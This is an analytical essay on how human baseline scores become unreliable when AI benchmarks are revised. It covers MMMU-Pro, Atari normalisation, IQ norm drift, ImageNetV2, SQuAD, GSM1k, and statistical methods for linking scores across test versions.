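MMMU is a benchmark of college-level questions that combine text and images. Its successor, MMMU-Pro, has a human score even though nobody took the new test. The original human score comes from 90 college seniors, three in each of 30 subjects. *MMMU* (2023) reports overall scores of 76.2% for the worst, 82.6% for the middle and 88.6% for the best.

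Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made *MMMU-Pro* harder than the original benchmark in three steps. They removed questions that language models could answer without seeing the image, then raised the number of answer options from four to ten, and finally made a second copy of every question as a screenshot or photo. *MMMU-Pro* has 1,730 questions in each format.

Testing experts again would have been slow and costly, so Yue and colleagues reused the students' old answers to the 577 questions that came from MMMU's validation set. The students had been asked to write out their working. Where a student had done so, Yue and colleagues kept the old result, right or wrong. Where there was no working, they treated the answer as a guess and estimated how often a guess among the new options would succeed. They assumed that people would do equally well with screenshots. This table shows how the middle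 human score and GPT-4o, then one of the best models, changed at each step:

| | Original MMMU | After filtering, four options | Ten options | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle human score | 82.6% | 82.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Gap | 13.5 | 17.4 | 26.8 | 31.1 |

The filtering step is sound for human scores. It removes tasks, and the old human answers cover a third of those that remain. Filtering hardly changes the human score but lowers GPT-4o's by more than four points, presumably because the makers removed questions that models in general could answer using a shortcut. This is the reverse of the selection effect in GPQA Diamond, since the questions were removed based on models' successes.

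Carrying the human score over to ten options is much less reliable. Extra options change the input, so by the procedure above people should answer the questions again. A student who miscalculates and doesn't find the result among four options knows to check the working, but a list of ten may include the wrong result. In *HumanVQA*, people scored 16 to 21 points lower with extra options. Part of that drop came from losing lucky guesses, which are common when there are only two options, but an estimated loss of 1.3 points still looks small by comparison.

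The formula for guesses also differs from the text, which describes a random choice from the expanded options, with about a one-in-ten chance of success. The published equation multiplies the number of answers without working by their share of all answers. The difference is slight in practice. In art and design, six of the middle group's 84 answers had no working. The equation gives 0.4 of a right answer, which rounds to zero, while a one-in-ten chance would give 0.6, which rounds to one.

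Adding wrong options should almost never make a question easier, so the students' old score with four options is a reasonable upper limit on what they would score on the same questions with ten. A model that scored above 82.1% on MMMU-Pro would very probably be ahead of the middle group, and one above 88.6% would be ahead of the best. GPT-4o averaged about 52% over the two formats. The extra options and screenshots would have had to lower human scores by some 30 points for GPT-4o to match them, so it was safe to conclude that it trailed people, even with a rough human score.

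### Atari and the frozen human score

The longest-running case of a carried-forward human score comes from Atari video games. Since 2015, researchers have tested game-playing systems, or agents, on dozens of these games. Scores in different games aren't comparable, because one game may give a few points for a good session and another may give thousands. The usual solution is the human-normalised score:

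$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}} .$$

An agent that does no better than random button presses gets 0%, and one that matches the human player gets 100%. The human scores come from a 2015 paper on DQN, the first of these agents to do well on many games with the same design and settings.

The rules of the test have since changed several times, while the human scores in the formula have stayed the same. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) describe the changes in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* The original simulator always responds the same way to the same moves, so an agent can memorise a winning sequence. Under newer rules, the simulator repeats a move 25% of the time, so memorised sequences no longer work. Some researchers ended a training game when the agent lost its first life, which helps it learn to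 avoid dying, while others continued until the game was over. Some gave the agent only the buttons that matter in each game, and others gave it all 18 possible actions.

The time limit has an especially simple effect. Some studies stopped each game after five minutes and others after 30. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, and its score grows steadily with time. Take an invented game in which random play earns 200 points, the human player earned 1,200, and an agent collects 1,200 in five minutes. Its normalised score is

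$$\frac{1200-200}{1200-200}=100\% .$$

If the limit rises to 30 minutes, the agent collects 7,200 points and its normalised score is 700%, even though it plays no better than before.

An old human score can stand when a revision affects only how agents learn, as ending training games early does. If the revision shortens the time limit, researchers could cut off recordings of the human games at the new limit and read off the score, but a longer limit requires people to play again. Randomly repeating moves changes the game itself. A person whose controller sometimes repeated a move would probably score lower too, so comparing agents under the newer rules with an old human score makes them look worse than they are.

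Toromanoff and colleagues measured how Rainbow, then the leading agent, performed when trained with random repetition of actions, no information about lost lives and the full set of actions. They compared its scores with human world records, which exist for 58 of the 61 games. Rainbow's median was 4.20% of the way from random play to the record in the original results and 2.61% under the new conditions. Some of the difference may come from their own implementation of Rainbow, but it is almost as large as the improvement from DQN to Rainbow, which took several years of research.

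Their second criticism is that the human score is a beginner's. On the usual scale, where that score is 100%, Rainbow had a median of 200% and the world records have a median of about 4,400%. "Superhuman" in this literature therefore meant better than one modest reference score, and the best people were still far ahead in most games. Agents improved quickly afterwards. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists several with medians between about 25% and 51% of the world records.

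The records are a useful corrective, but they don't give a like-for-like comparison either. A record is the best result from an unknown number of attempts, often after several hours of continuous play, while researchers average an agent's score over many games. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit to make the comparison fairer, which raised Rainbow's median only from 2.61% to 2.83%, but they still had to compare an average with a best-ever result.

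### Charts that set human performance to 100%

Many charts of AI progress draw human performance as a flat line at 100% and plot models relative to it. That 100% is a particular human score on each benchmark, so any problems with that score affect the comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a prominent example, shows the best model of each year on 11 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, MMMU and OSWorld, as a percentage of the "established human baseline".

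GPQA Diamond has three candidates for that baseline. Inspect Evals measured 92.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, which is 143% of the experts' score on the full set, 133% of the new panel's and 114% of the original checkers'. The chart's axis goes up to 120%, so its makers probably used the original checkers' score or something close to it. The checkers' score is the cautious choice for a claim about models, but selection inflated it.

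The baseline also determines when the line crosses 100%, the point at which models overtake experts. Among the OpenAI results listed in *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time*, the first model above 69.7% is o1, from December 2024, and the first above 81.3% is GPT-5, from August 2025. Using the higher baseline therefore moves the crossing eight months later.

In the report, the best model scores 66.3% on OSWorld, "within 6 percentage points of human performance". The human score must therefore be the 72.36% that students scored in 2024, which puts the model at 92% of human performance. If people would score 80% on the current version, the model would be at 83% of human performance.

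Another problem with dividing by the human score is that the highest possible value depends on the benchmark. A perfect model reaches 143% if people scored 70%, but only 111% if they scored 90%. A line may therefore flatten at 111% because models already answer every question correctly. Readers can also mistake the percentages for ordinary scores. The report describes performance on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, as rising from about 60% to "close to 100%" in a year. Elsewhere it gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models of 2025, a score of about 77% on the same benchmark. The higher figure only makes sense as a share of a human score of roughly 80%, and a reader who misses this will think the benchmark was almost solved.

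A chart can avoid most of these problems by plotting the models' actual scores and drawing the human score as a separate line, labelled with its date, the people tested and the benchmark version. The human line should stop where the benchmark changed and nobody tested people again.

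## What happened when people took both versions

The most direct way to measure how a revision changes human scores is to give both versions to the same people. Publishers of intelligence tests have done this for decades. AI researchers have done it less often, but in several studies they have tested people and models on an old set of tasks and a new set built to match it.

### Intelligence tests and the Flynn effect

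An IQ score compares a person with the test's norm group, a large representative sample that the publisher tested when the test was new. The publisher sets the scale so that the group's average is 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. People who take the test later are scored against the same group, even if it was tested decades ago.

Test manuals often report how the same people did on a new test and on the one before it. In the early 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, noticed that these people always scored higher on the older test. *Searching for Justice* (Flynn, 1999) gives the example of children who averaged 100 on the WISC-R, which has norms from 1972, and 108 on its predecessor, the WISC, which has norms from 1947 and 1948. The 1972 norm group set a higher standard than the earlier one, so an average performance in 1972 would have been well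 above average in the late 1940s.

After a journal found this evidence too fragmentary, Flynn searched for every study in which one group had taken two or more of the leading IQ tests. He published the results in 1984 and added to them a few years later. Across 73 studies with 7,500 participants aged 2 to 48, white Americans had gained 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year. Psychologists now call this rise the Flynn effect.

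If scores rise at that rate, the average person who takes a test with norms that are $t$ years old will score about

$$100 + 0.3\,t .$$

With 25-year-old norms, the average person today scores 107.5, and about 69% of people score above the old average. A model that matched today's average person would also score 107.5, and its developer could announce that it had surpassed the average human.

The rise is too slow to matter much for most AI benchmarks. Over two years it is 0.6 points, or 4% of a standard deviation. The size of the rise also depends on what a test contains. Flynn reports gains of about 18 points in 30 years on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract patterns, but small gains or none on school achievement tests.

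A version effect can easily be mistaken for a real change in the people tested. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* used records from special education evaluations in nine US school districts and found that children who took an older test first and a newer one later scored substantially lower the second time, while children who took the WISC-R both times scored slightly higher. A school that looked only at the first group might have concluded that its special education was harming the children.

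Newer norms are not the only possible cause of a lower score on a new version, since the questions may also differ. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for the Flynn effect in two ways, using data from 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three versions of the WISC between 1957 and 1999. Scores fell when a new version arrived, and they also rose from one generation of children to the next. Comparing versions showed larger gains on puzzle-like tasks than on verbal ones, while comparing generations showed modestly larger gains on verbal tasks. The overall effect is well supported, but a correction for a particular skill would be much less certain.

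The rate of drift can also change. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) analysed results for 186 people aged 16 to 90 who took the 2008 and 2024 versions of the leading adult IQ test about four weeks apart. Some took the old version first and others the new one, so that practice would not favour either. Another 98 sixteen-year-olds took the new adult test and the current children's test. Both comparisons showed a drift of 1.2 points per decade instead of the expected three.

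This matters in American courts because the US Supreme Court has barred the execution of people with an intellectual disability. Diagnostic guidelines recommend subtracting 0.3 points from a score for every year since the publisher collected the norms, which comes to about five points for the 2008 test. At the newly measured rate, the correction would be about two points. The samples are fairly small, and Winter and colleagues warn that the result does not extend to children. Still, if 50 years of evidence about earlier revisions was not enough to predict the effect of this one, AI developers should be wary of guessing a version effect from an earlier revision of their benchmark.

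### Schools that were all above average

American school tests of the 1980s had a similar problem. They compared pupils with a national sample from an earlier year, and *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* (Cannell, 1987) reported that all 50 states were above the national average. Cannell estimated that 90% of school districts and 70% of tested students were above average, according to Education Week (1987).

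Outdated norms could produce this result if pupils had improved since the national sample took the test. Teaching to the test could also produce it, if pupils learned the material on one particular test without learning much more of the subject. CTB, a test publisher, compared students who took one of its tests in 1987 with a national sample from 1981 and found gains in every grade. According to Education Week (1988), CTB concluded that achievement had really gone up. But either real improvement or teaching to the test could raise scores on one test, and the publisher had an interest in the answer.

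Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, found a way to separate the two. A large, poor urban district had used one commercial test (Test C) until 1986 and then switched to another (Test B). In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The results below are in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade, the national midpoint for pupils tested that spring.

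| Year | Test | Mathematics score of the median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, the district's last year with it | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, the district's first year with it | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.83 |
| 1990 | Test C, same answers with newer norms | 3.7 |

In the district's own results, mathematics scores fell by half a school year when Test B replaced Test C, then recovered completely. But pupils who later took Test C scored about four months below those of 1986, so the recovery was largely specific to Test B. Outdated norms made a smaller difference. Replacing Test C's norms with newer ones lowered the score by only a month or two, and with norms of similar age, the median school still scored about six months higher on Test B than on Test C.

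About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, so differences between groups of pupils can't explain the gap in their scores. In mathematics the median pupil was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C, again using the newer norms. In reading the difference was only four percentile points. To check whether pupils tried less hard when researchers tested them, Koretz and colleagues also gave some pupils a second form of Test B, with different questions. The scores were almost the same as on the district's own test.

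The gap between the tests varied greatly between schools. One school scored more than three years higher on Test B than on Test C, while a few scored slightly higher on Test C. Subtracting the average gap from every school's score would have given badly wrong results for many of them.

The study shows that much of the gain did not carry over to another test, but it gives weaker evidence of why. Koretz and colleagues infer that teachers concentrated on the content of Test B. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, disputes the idea that high stakes alone inflate scores and draws attention to lax security and cheating. Cannell's follow-up report accused educators of helping pupils cheat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Help Students Cheat on Tests, Study Charges*. Narrower teaching, lax security and cheating would each raise scores on the test in use and leave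 scores on the old one unchanged.

### ImageNet and ImageNetV2

AI developers can also fit their systems to one test. By 2019, researchers had spent about ten years improving models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a model has to sort into 1,000 categories. That year, one group repeated the original procedure to collect a new set of photographs, called ImageNetV2. Even the best models scored 11 points lower on the new set. The models might have depended on peculiarities of the old photographs, or the new ones might have been harder.

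Testing people helps to decide between these explanations. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues shuffled together 1,000 images from each set. Five of the researchers then labelled all 2,000 over four weeks, spending a median of 36 hours on the task. They had trained on other ImageNet pictures, and while labelling they could consult 100 example photographs of each category and a guide they had written.

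The researchers also changed the scoring. ImageNet accepts one label per picture, although about a fifth of the pictures have more than one valid label, such as a desk with a laptop and a mug on it. Shankar and colleagues accepted any label that reviewers judged correct. These are the scores of the five people and three of the 72 models (the changes come from unrounded scores):

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Change |
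|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | −0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | −0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | +0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | −0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | −0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | −8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | −5.3 |
| FixRes, the best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | −5.9 |

People's scores barely changed from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, while all the models' scores fell by 5 to 8 points. FixRes scored higher than two of the five people on ImageNet but lower than all five on ImageNetV2. The new pictures were therefore not much harder for trained people, although with 1,000 images from each set, the test could miss a real change of a point or two in one person's accuracy.

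Part of the original 11-point fall did come from the scoring. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) found that ImageNetV2 has more pictures with several valid labels, and attributed a substantial part of the fall to them. A model loses points on such a picture if it names a correct object other than the labelled one. But Shankar and colleagues had already allowed for multiple valid labels, and the models they tested still fell by more than 5 points.

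Three of the five people had reviewed the test images while preparing the answer key, so they might have remembered some answers. Those three didn't look at the data for six months before training began, and the scores of the two who had never seen the images, D and E, were just as steady across the two versions. A more serious limitation is that all five were highly trained researchers. Shankar and colleagues ask whether people with less training would be equally steady.

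The study also gives a better estimate of human accuracy than the score developers used in 2015, when they first claimed superhuman accuracy on ImageNet. That score came from one person who had labelled 1,500 images. The five people in the study scored 3 to 9 points higher than the best models of early 2015.

### New test sets for SQuAD

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues did the same for SQuAD 1.1, the reading test whose human score came from online workers. They built four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each. One used different articles from Wikipedia, the original source, and the other three used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They paid online workers to write the questions and answers and followed the original procedure almost exactly, so the main difference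 was the source of the text.

The graduate students and postdocs among the authors served as the human test-takers. After practising on 500 questions with feedback, they answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from an original one. The researchers also ran more than 100 models that other teams had submitted to the SQuAD results table. The score, known as F1, measures how far the words of an answer overlap with a reference answer. People scored 95.1 on the original test, and these were the changes on the new ones:

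| New test set | People | Average model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −2.7 | −1.5 |
| New York Times | −0.1 | −3.8 |
| Reddit | −2.9 | −14.0 |
| Amazon | −3.0 | −17.4 |

The best model, XLNet, had also scored 95.1 on the original test. On the new Wikipedia questions it was still level with people, at 92.3 to their 92.4. On the Amazon reviews, the same model scored 81.7 and the same people scored 92.1, a lead of about ten points for people.

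The new Wikipedia questions seem to have been slightly harder for everyone, or their reference answers slightly less reliable, but neither affects the comparison. Newer models' scores fell no further than older models' scores, which suggests that years of competition had not fitted the models to the particular questions in the original test. The models were weak on unfamiliar kinds of text. They had learned the task from Wikipedia passages, while the people had been reading reviews and online discussions for years.

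Today's models train on far more varied text than these older models did, and that text probably includes product reviews. Even in 2020, a model trained on several question-answering collections did better on the Reddit and Amazon questions than any model trained on SQuAD alone, though it still scored below people. But a current model's score could drop in the same way if a revision introduces something rare in its training data, such as a new kind of software.

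### How GSM1k's makers checked its difficulty

In 2021, OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. Because the problems are public, they may be in a model's training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote 1,205 new problems in the same style for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They kept this new set, GSM1k, private. A lower score on GSM1k would be a sign of memorisation only if its problems were no harder, so they tested people on both sets.

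In one check, 19 people were repeatedly shown four old problems and one new one, and earned a reward for picking out the new one. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The old and new problems therefore look alike, but they could still differ in difficulty.

In the more direct check, fourteen people solved as many GSM8K problems as they could in 15 minutes, with a reward for each one solved. The researchers then repeated the test with GSM1k. On average, people solved 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8K, or perhaps slightly easier.

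This is reasonable evidence against a large difference in difficulty, but a small one could easily have gone undetected. Individual results varied by about one problem in each test, so with 14 people a difference of 0.29 problems could be due to chance. If people took the GSM8K test first, practice may also have helped them on the second test. The number of problems someone finishes in 15 minutes depends partly on speed, while the models' scores measure only accuracy.

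Some models' scores fell by as much as 8 points, while the best models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word tended to fall further. These drops resemble the school results, where scores fell when pupils moved from a test they had prepared for to one they hadn't. As in the schools, a lower score on new questions did not mean that the test-taker had learned nothing. The small model Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

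### When people and models shift by different amounts

A benchmark maker who can't afford to test people again may be tempted to run a model on both versions and assume that people would shift by the same amount. The human score on the new version would then be

$$H_{\text{new}} \approx H_{\text{old}} + (M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}).$$

The ImageNet and SQuAD studies measured all four scores, so we can use their results to check this shortcut. The table uses the best model's scores in each study and, for ImageNet, the five people's average scores.

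| New test | Old human score | Estimate from the model's shift | Measured human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, new Wikipedia articles | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 95.2 | 89.3 | 94.6 |
| SQuAD, Amazon reviews | 95.1 | 81.7 | 92.1 |

The estimate is exactly right for the new Wikipedia questions, whose material came from the same source as before. It is five points too low for ImageNetV2 and ten points too low for the Amazon reviews, because those changes hurt models much more than people. In both cases the old human score would have been a better guess. Likewise, GPT-4's eight-point gain from the WorkBench corrections is a sign that the revision mattered, but it doesn't measure how much people would gain.

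A revision that changes only the mix of tasks can also shift human and model scores by different amounts. The people in the ImageNet study had the most trouble with animals, especially dog breeds. On all the original images, FixRes scored 95.5% and people averaged 95.2%. On inanimate objects alone, FixRes scored 95.0% and people averaged 98.4%. Dropping the animals would therefore put the model more than three points behind, even with the remaining images and answers unchanged.

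These results don't make it safe to keep an old human score after an ordinary benchmark revision. ImageNetV2, the new SQuAD sets and GSM1k were replications whose makers tried hard to keep the difficulty constant. Repairs and harder editions are meant to change a test's difficulty or the answers it accepts. In *HumanVQA*, for example, extra answer options sharply lowered people's scores. The human scores in the ImageNet and SQuAD studies also began at about 95%, so they had little room to rise. A group that scored 72% partly because of faulty grading could gain far more from a repair.

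Researchers have tested people on some newer benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, but different people took each version, so the change in human scores doesn't isolate the effect of the revision.

To measure that, a benchmark maker can copy the design of the IQ studies, in which one group takes both versions and half the group starts with the new one. If the versions share tasks, each person should see each shared task only once, because repeating a task raises scores, as it did in the browser study by Yin and colleagues.

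## Linking scores from different versions

When benchmark makers can't retest people on every task, they can sometimes estimate what the old human score would be on the new version. This is an example of linking, which uses a statistical method to place scores from two test versions on a common scale. Most links rely on an anchor, which is a task, person or model measured on both versions. Exam boards link scores routinely, and their experience is a good guide to what could work for benchmarks.

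### How exam boards equate two forms

Large exams usually have several forms, each with its own questions. Kolen (2025) explains in *Module 6 Linking and Equating I CTT Methods* that these forms differ somewhat in difficulty, however carefully the writers match them. Equating adjusts the scores for this difference, so that candidates can expect the same result whichever form they take.

The simplest way to equate two forms is to give both to the same people. A board can also hand the forms out alternately, without an anchor, so that two large groups of about equal ability each take one form. It then treats two scores as equivalent if the same percentage of candidates score at or below each. Moses notes in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (2025) that the second design avoids fatigue and practice effects but needs more people.

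The groups often differ in ability, for example because they sit the exam in different months. In that case, boards put some of the same questions in both forms. If the second group does worse on the shared questions, the board can tell that this group is weaker and allow for this when comparing the forms. The shared questions need to represent the whole test, or the comparison of the two groups will be misleading.

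Moses lists six requirements for equating, which real tests are unlikely to meet perfectly. The two forms must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, and with equal and high reliability. Candidates of any ability must have no reason to prefer one form. The conversion between forms must be the same whichever group of people the board uses to estimate it, and converting a score to the other form and back must return the original score. Pairs of tests that fall short of these requirements can still be linked, but their scores are not interchangeable.

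Many benchmark revisions are much less similar to the earlier version than equating requires. OSWorld 2.0, for instance, replaced two-minute tasks with workflows that take people 1.6 hours. *Module 10 Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025) warns that no equating procedure works adequately for tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability, although some practitioners hope that modern statistical models can handle such differences.

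### The one-parameter model

Item response theory is a family of models that relate a test-taker's ability to the chance of success on each task. In the simplest, the one-parameter or Rasch model, person $j$ has an ability $\theta_j$, task $i$ has a difficulty $b_i$, and

$$\Pr(\text{person } j \text{ solves task } i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}} .$$

A person whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower.

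Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters in this formula. If we add 5 to every ability and every difficulty, all the predictions stay the same. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, so numbers from separate analyses of two versions can't be compared directly.

Tasks that appear in both versions solve this problem. Suppose their difficulties average 0.2 in the analysis of the old version and −0.3 in the analysis of the new one. The tasks are identical, so the difference must come from the two analyses having different zero points. Adding 0.5 to every ability and difficulty in the new analysis puts both versions on the old scale. *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams* (2023) describes the general form of this step, which is a linear transformation. In the one-parameter model, the transformation only adds a constant.

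A simplified example shows how this yields a human score. It treats each group as one typical person and assumes the tasks within each set are equally hard. It uses odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) because, in this model, moving to a harder set of tasks divides everyone's odds by the same number.

| | Shared old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original group | 72% (odds 2.57) | Not tested |
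| New group | 60% (odds 1.50) | 50% (odds 1.00) |

The new group's odds on the new tasks are its odds on the old tasks divided by 1.5. If the same holds for the original group, its odds on the new tasks are 2.57 divided by 1.5, or 1.71, which is a score of 63%. Using the new group's 50% instead would underestimate the original group's score by 13 points.

The calculation assumes that a single ability explains success on all the tasks and that the tasks have the same order of difficulty for everyone. People and models often violate the second assumption. In the ImageNet study, for example, animals were harder than objects for people but not for the best model. An analyst who wants a human score should therefore estimate the difficulties from human results alone.

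The one-parameter model also predicts that a very weak test-taker will fail almost everything, which is wrong for multiple-choice tests because some guesses are correct. More complex models add a guessing rate for each task and let some tasks separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others. They fit real data better, but they have more numbers to estimate. According to the National Academies' *Uncommon Measures* (1999), even the basic approach applies only when all the items assess the same material, and it needs many items and a large, representative group of test-takers.

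### Testing a new group on a sample of tasks

Few benchmark makers can recruit thousands of people, but smaller studies can still be useful. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 equating methods on data from 1,000 real exams. They split each exam into two overlapping forms, applied each method to data from only some candidates, and checked the results against the full data. With 100 or fewer candidates per form, Rasch methods were among the most accurate. Other methods consistently outperformed "identity equating", which uses the old score unchanged, as a developer does when carrying forward a baseline.

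The forms in that study came from the same exam, so they were more alike than two versions of a benchmark may be. With that caution, suppose a revision has left 150 tasks unchanged and added 150 new or rewritten ones. Researchers could link the versions with 100 new participants:

1. Draw 50 unchanged tasks and 50 new ones at random, making sure that each sample covers the main types of task.
2. Give each person ten tasks from each sample in mixed order. Every task then gets 20 attempts, and the study needs 2,000 attempts in total, compared with 6,000 for the whole benchmark.
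3. Grade the original group's saved answers and the new ones with the same scorer.
4. Estimate the difficulties, and check that the unchanged tasks rank in roughly the same order for both groups. A task that has become much easier may have leaked, and one that has become harder may depend on a website that has changed.
5. Estimate the original group's score on the new tasks and combine it with their score on the unchanged ones. Publish the new group's own scores as well.

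If the new participants represent the people a developer wants to compare a model with, their score is already a human baseline for the new version, and no link is needed. Linking is most useful when the original group is hard to replace, such as a panel of specialists. But it then relies on the specialists and the new participants finding the same tasks hard, which is doubtful if some tasks need professional knowledge.

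This design requires the original group's result on each task. If only their total score is available, researchers can give the new group a random sample of all the tasks in the old version, including the faulty ones, use the original scorer, and compare the two groups' overall scores.

### Three links made with models

Running a model is much cheaper than recruiting people, so AI researchers have mostly used models as anchors. In the simplest case, GPT-4 scored 49% on the original WorkBench and 57% on the corrected version. WorkBench has 690 tasks, so the eight-point rise is about 55 extra passes. Styles and Miller count 56 tasks whose wording or answer changed, or 90 to 95 if other corrections to data and scoring are included. The 56 tasks could account for the whole rise only if GPT-4 had newly passed almost all of them, so some of the extra passes probably came from the other corrections.

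On the old version, GPT-4 scored six points higher in the re-run than the 43% published in 2024. This difference may come from the software that runs the model or from chance. Comparing the published score with the new 57% would show a 14-point gain and wrongly attribute all of it to the revision.

One model can show how far its own score moved, but not whether stronger and weaker models moved by the same amount. Costa examined this in the August 2026 audit by fitting a line to the scores of several systems on both versions:

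$$g(\text{new score})=\alpha+\beta\, g(\text{old score}).$$

The function $g$ is the scale on which the analyst compares the scores, such as plain percentages or logarithms. A slope $\beta$ of 1 means the revision shifted every system's score by the same amount on that scale. A larger slope means the revision widened the differences between systems.

Costa's first case is the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation group METR. A model's horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) announced a revision that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, for a total of 228. It lists old and new horizons for seven models:

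| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision lowered the horizons of the weakest models and raised those of the strongest, so the average change in this table, on a logarithmic scale, is a fall of only about 4%. Adjusting an old horizon by that average would barely change it, and would be wrong for most of the models.

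For seven systems, Costa finds a slope of 1.206 when new horizons are plotted against old ones on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If one model's old horizon is twice another's, its new horizon would be about 2.3 times as long. The same calculation on the seven models in the table gives a slope of about 1.26, so Costa probably used slightly different systems or figures. The stretching also makes the trend steeper. METR estimates that since 2023 horizons have doubled every 131 days on the new version, compared with every 165 days on the old one.

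At the same time, METR changed the software that runs the models. On the old tasks, the new software lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to chance, but the slope reflects the software too. METR also revised its estimates of how long people need for 26 tasks. It has measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimates the rest.

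Costa's second case is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Six systems had taken both, and the slope depends heavily on the scale:

| Scale | Slope | What a slope of 1 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 1.312 | Every system loses the same number of points |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 | Every system loses the same proportion of its score |
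| Logit, the logarithm of the odds | 0.976 | Every system's odds shrink by the same factor |
| Probit, a similar scale based on the bell curve | 1.043 | Every system shifts equally along the bell curve |

Two systems ten percentage points apart on MMLU would be about 13 points apart on MMLU-Pro, but on the logit scale the revision appears to shift all systems equally. Logit and probit suit percentages better because they can't produce scores below 0 or above 100%, though this doesn't prove that either is right. Costa also notes that MMLU-Pro changed the question selection, the answer options and the reasoning required, so even a slope of exactly 1 wouldn't show that the two tests measure the same ability.

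Six or seven systems are too few to settle the question. Costa calculates that these comparisons would detect a slope 25% away from 1 about four times out of five, but would often miss a smaller departure. Detecting a 10% departure equally reliably would take roughly 23 shared systems for MMLU and 31 for METR, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. Choosing systems from across the old score range could reduce these numbers. Many older models can no longer be run, so planning a set of shared systems when a new benchmark version comes out is much easier than assembling one later.

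### Applying a model's shift to a human score

Suppose people had scored 72% on the old WorkBench, and we want to test whether GPT-4's results could stand in for re-testing them. The simplest estimate of their score on the new version adds GPT-4's eight-point gain, which gives 80%.

The logit scale gives a lower answer. The corrections multiplied GPT-4's odds of success by

$$\frac{0.57/0.43}{0.49/0.51}\approx 1.38 .$$

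People's score of 72% corresponds to odds of 2.57. Multiplying those odds by 1.38, the same factor as for GPT-4, gives 3.55, or a score of about 78%. It is also reasonable to assume that the corrections turned the same share of failures into passes for people as for GPT-4. GPT-4 had failed 51% of the tasks and gained eight points, so about 16% of its failures became passes. Applying that share to people's 28% failure rate adds 4.4 points and gives about 76%. A model that scored 79% would be ahead of people under both of these rules, but behind them under the first rule, which adds eight points to their score and gives 80%.

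A better choice of scale would not settle the matter, because all three rules assume that the faults affected people and GPT-4 alike. For WorkBench this seems unlikely, to judge from some of the faults that Styles and Miller corrected:

| Fault in the old version | Would the correction help people? |
|---|---|
| Ten emails had line breaks shown as a backslash and an "n", and an exact copy failed | Probably very little, since most people would start a new line |
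| The instruction said "more than" when the answer key used "less than" | Yes, because a person who followed the instruction also failed |
| A search returned at most five results, so nobody could count all the tasks on a board | Yes if people used the same search tool, no if they could see the whole board |
| Tool descriptions didn't list the allowed values | No, if people chose the values from a menu |

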